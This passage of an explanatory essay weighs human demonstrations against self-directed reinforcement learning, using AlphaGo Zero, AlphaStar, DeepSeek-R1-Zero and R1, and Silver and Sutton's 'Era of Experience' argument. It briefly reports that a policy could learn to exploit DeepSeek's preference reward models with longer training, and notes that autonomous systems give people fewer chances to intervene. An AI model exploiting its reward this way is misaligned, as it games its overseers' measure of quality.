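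*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random play. Its search usually found stronger moves than its network chose alone, so the team trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network then made the search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger copy, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

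Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes computer scientist Satinder Singh as saying the result suggests that reinforcement learning systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". The 100–0 match is weak evidence for this, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games, a newer type of network raised the program's Elo rating by over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's final lead over the version that beat Lee was 1,446 points, so network design could explain most of it.

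The match against AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because both programs used the same learning method and network design. But Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board and quick simulated games to judge positions. The match can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of starting with human games, or show whether Master would have caught up with more training.

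Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to imitate human play. The copy correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within a day of starting from random moves, so predicting human moves is evidently a different skill from winning. Because the copy had no reinforcement learning, this result concerns the limits of imitation alone.

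Human games could still restrict later learning through the search. Each simulated continuation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 to 1, and is 0 for an untried move. P is the probability the network gives the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the network gives 90% of the probability to a move worth 0.2. The search first tries a move with a probability of 1% after about 570 simulations, and one with a probability of 0.01% after about 4 million. AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 simulations per move in training, so it would normally miss a strong move if its network gave that move a probability of 0.01%.

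To prevent this, the program mixed random noise into the probabilities during self-play, with a weight of 25%. If the noise gives the unlikely move 4%, its probability rises to about 1% and the search tries it. AlphaGo Master learned by the same method, so starting from human play should have delayed its discovery of unusual moves but not prevented it.

### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, a later DeepMind program, relied heavily on human games. It played StarCraft II, in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units in real time, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues illustrate why new strategies are hard to discover with the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft before it can use them well, it loses more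 often, so training discourages it from building them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build and use aircraft effectively.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged it from departing from the policy it had learned by imitation. In some games it also earned a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings. The team tested these uses of human games in a simplified setting.

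| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

The game's built-in "very easy" bot scored 418, well above the learner trained without human games. Reinforcement learning without a penalty for straying from the demonstrations added only 84 points to imitation, and including the penalty added another 380. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the gain from the penalty to the learner continuing to explore a wide variety of human strategies.

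These runs used one map and stopped after 10 billion steps, so the learner that had no human games might have improved with more training. The runs also varied how AlphaStar used the human games, but not the quality of those games.

In the full version, imitation alone placed AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players, and 44 days of further training placed it above 99.8%. The penalty still allowed large improvements, but we can't tell from the ratings whether relaxing it late in training would have produced a stronger player.

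### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The closest equivalent among language models is a pair that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the same base model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that they skipped supervised fine-tuning for the first model, R1-Zero, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it explored. They note that human-written solutions often leave out steps such as reflecting on an approach and checking the result.

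R1-Zero's reward depended only on whether its final answer was correct and its response followed the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. The KL penalty was weak, and the team replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

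However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. The team brought examples back for the second model, R1, which went through four stages:

1. It imitated thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It trained with checkable answers, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. It imitated a larger set of about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey. These combined the best of its own answers with material on tasks other than reasoning.
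4. It trained with checkable answers again, and with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, stage 3 | R1, stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
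| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

On AIME, the first examples seem to have delayed R1's progress. They left it 19 points behind R1-Zero, and later training closed the gap. On CNMO and GPQA, R1 still trailed at the end, by 9 and 4 points. The first examples might have set a lasting limit there, but R1 also had to satisfy other goals, and Guo and colleagues found that the reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance. On Codeforces, R1 was ahead of R1-Zero from the first stage. On two other programming tests, it fell behind at first but finished ahead.

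R1-Zero also had more human help than AlphaGo Zero. Its base model was trained on large amounts of maths and code from the web, including worked reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore already produce plausible solutions when reinforcement learning began.

R1's last training stage comes closest to learning from human preferences, and the model's AlpacaEval score rose by more than 25 points during it. But the helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model, not by people. The team used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the policy could learn to exploit them with longer training.

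### The argument that human data is a ceiling

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) draw on systems such as AlphaGo Zero, whose development Silver led, to argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many fields, because new theorems and scientific discoveries lie outside existing human data. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond both views by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn mainly in the same way.

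"Welcome to the Era of Experience" makes a strong case against relying only on imitation, but a weaker one against starting with it. One of its main examples, AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also argue that a system can't discover strategies that experts undervalue if the experts rate its actions before seeing the consequences. AlphaGo Zero, for example, came to prefer corner sequences that were previously unknown. A professional comparing moves during training might have rejected them, but AlphaGo Zero learned from game results, which favoured them. This lasting limit on preference feedback would come from the experts' judgement rather than from poor demonstrations.

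The objection is weaker when people judge results. Silver and Sutton accept feedback from someone who has tasted a cake, rather than someone who has only read the recipe. The people who taught the Fetch arm watched complete movements before choosing between them, so their feedback was closer to the taster's.

Both men have since founded companies based on these ideas. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining. Three of the company's new cofounders worked on AlphaStar, where this approach struggled.

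Sutton co-founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. *AI Must Evolve on Its Own Like a Baby*, a Chinese news report by Hu Hanyan (2026), says he acknowledged in a talk that month that the design he proposes can't be built yet. Both companies are betting on the argument, but neither provides evidence for it yet.

### Reasons to keep demonstrations

One reason to start with demonstrations is that a learner may never succeed by chance. Jiang and colleagues call imitation essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or can't produce enough good answers to learn from. This problem doesn't arise in Go because every game has a winner, so even two random players produce wins to learn from. In StarCraft, weaker strategies also won games, but those wins did little to help the learner find stronger ones.

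Exploration can also be dangerous. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, but a medical system can't try random prescriptions on patients. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, a model that handled prescription refill requests imitated common medication-safety procedures before it began reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience increases some safety risks, because people have fewer chances to intervene when a system acts alone for long periods. They argue that people could correct a faulty reward when they notice signs of trouble, but this works only if the early mistakes are reversible.

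For some goals, the only score is human opinion. Guo and colleagues say it is hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, so for these they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. Silver and Sutton propose a reward that combines measurable signals, such as heart rate or exam results, and adapts to what users say they want. This would require fewer human judgements, but people would still have to say whether the system had chosen the right signals.

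### Practice in 2026

R1-Zero had learned to reason without an imitation stage, but DeepSeek still used one in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models for different fields, each trained with initial fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The company replaced a later stage of mixed reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's word probabilities for them.

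*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then distillation as the standard approach. It uses no new training algorithm and attributes almost all of the model's improvement to larger, more varied and more easily checked training tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning usually gives the best reported results when a reliable reward model is available.

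Distillation is a form of imitation, so DeepSeek's models now learn by imitation at the end of training as well as at the beginning. The teacher corrects answers that the student writes, which avoids one weakness of fixed demonstrations. But a flawed teacher can still pass on its mistakes, and no reinforcement learning stage follows to fix them.
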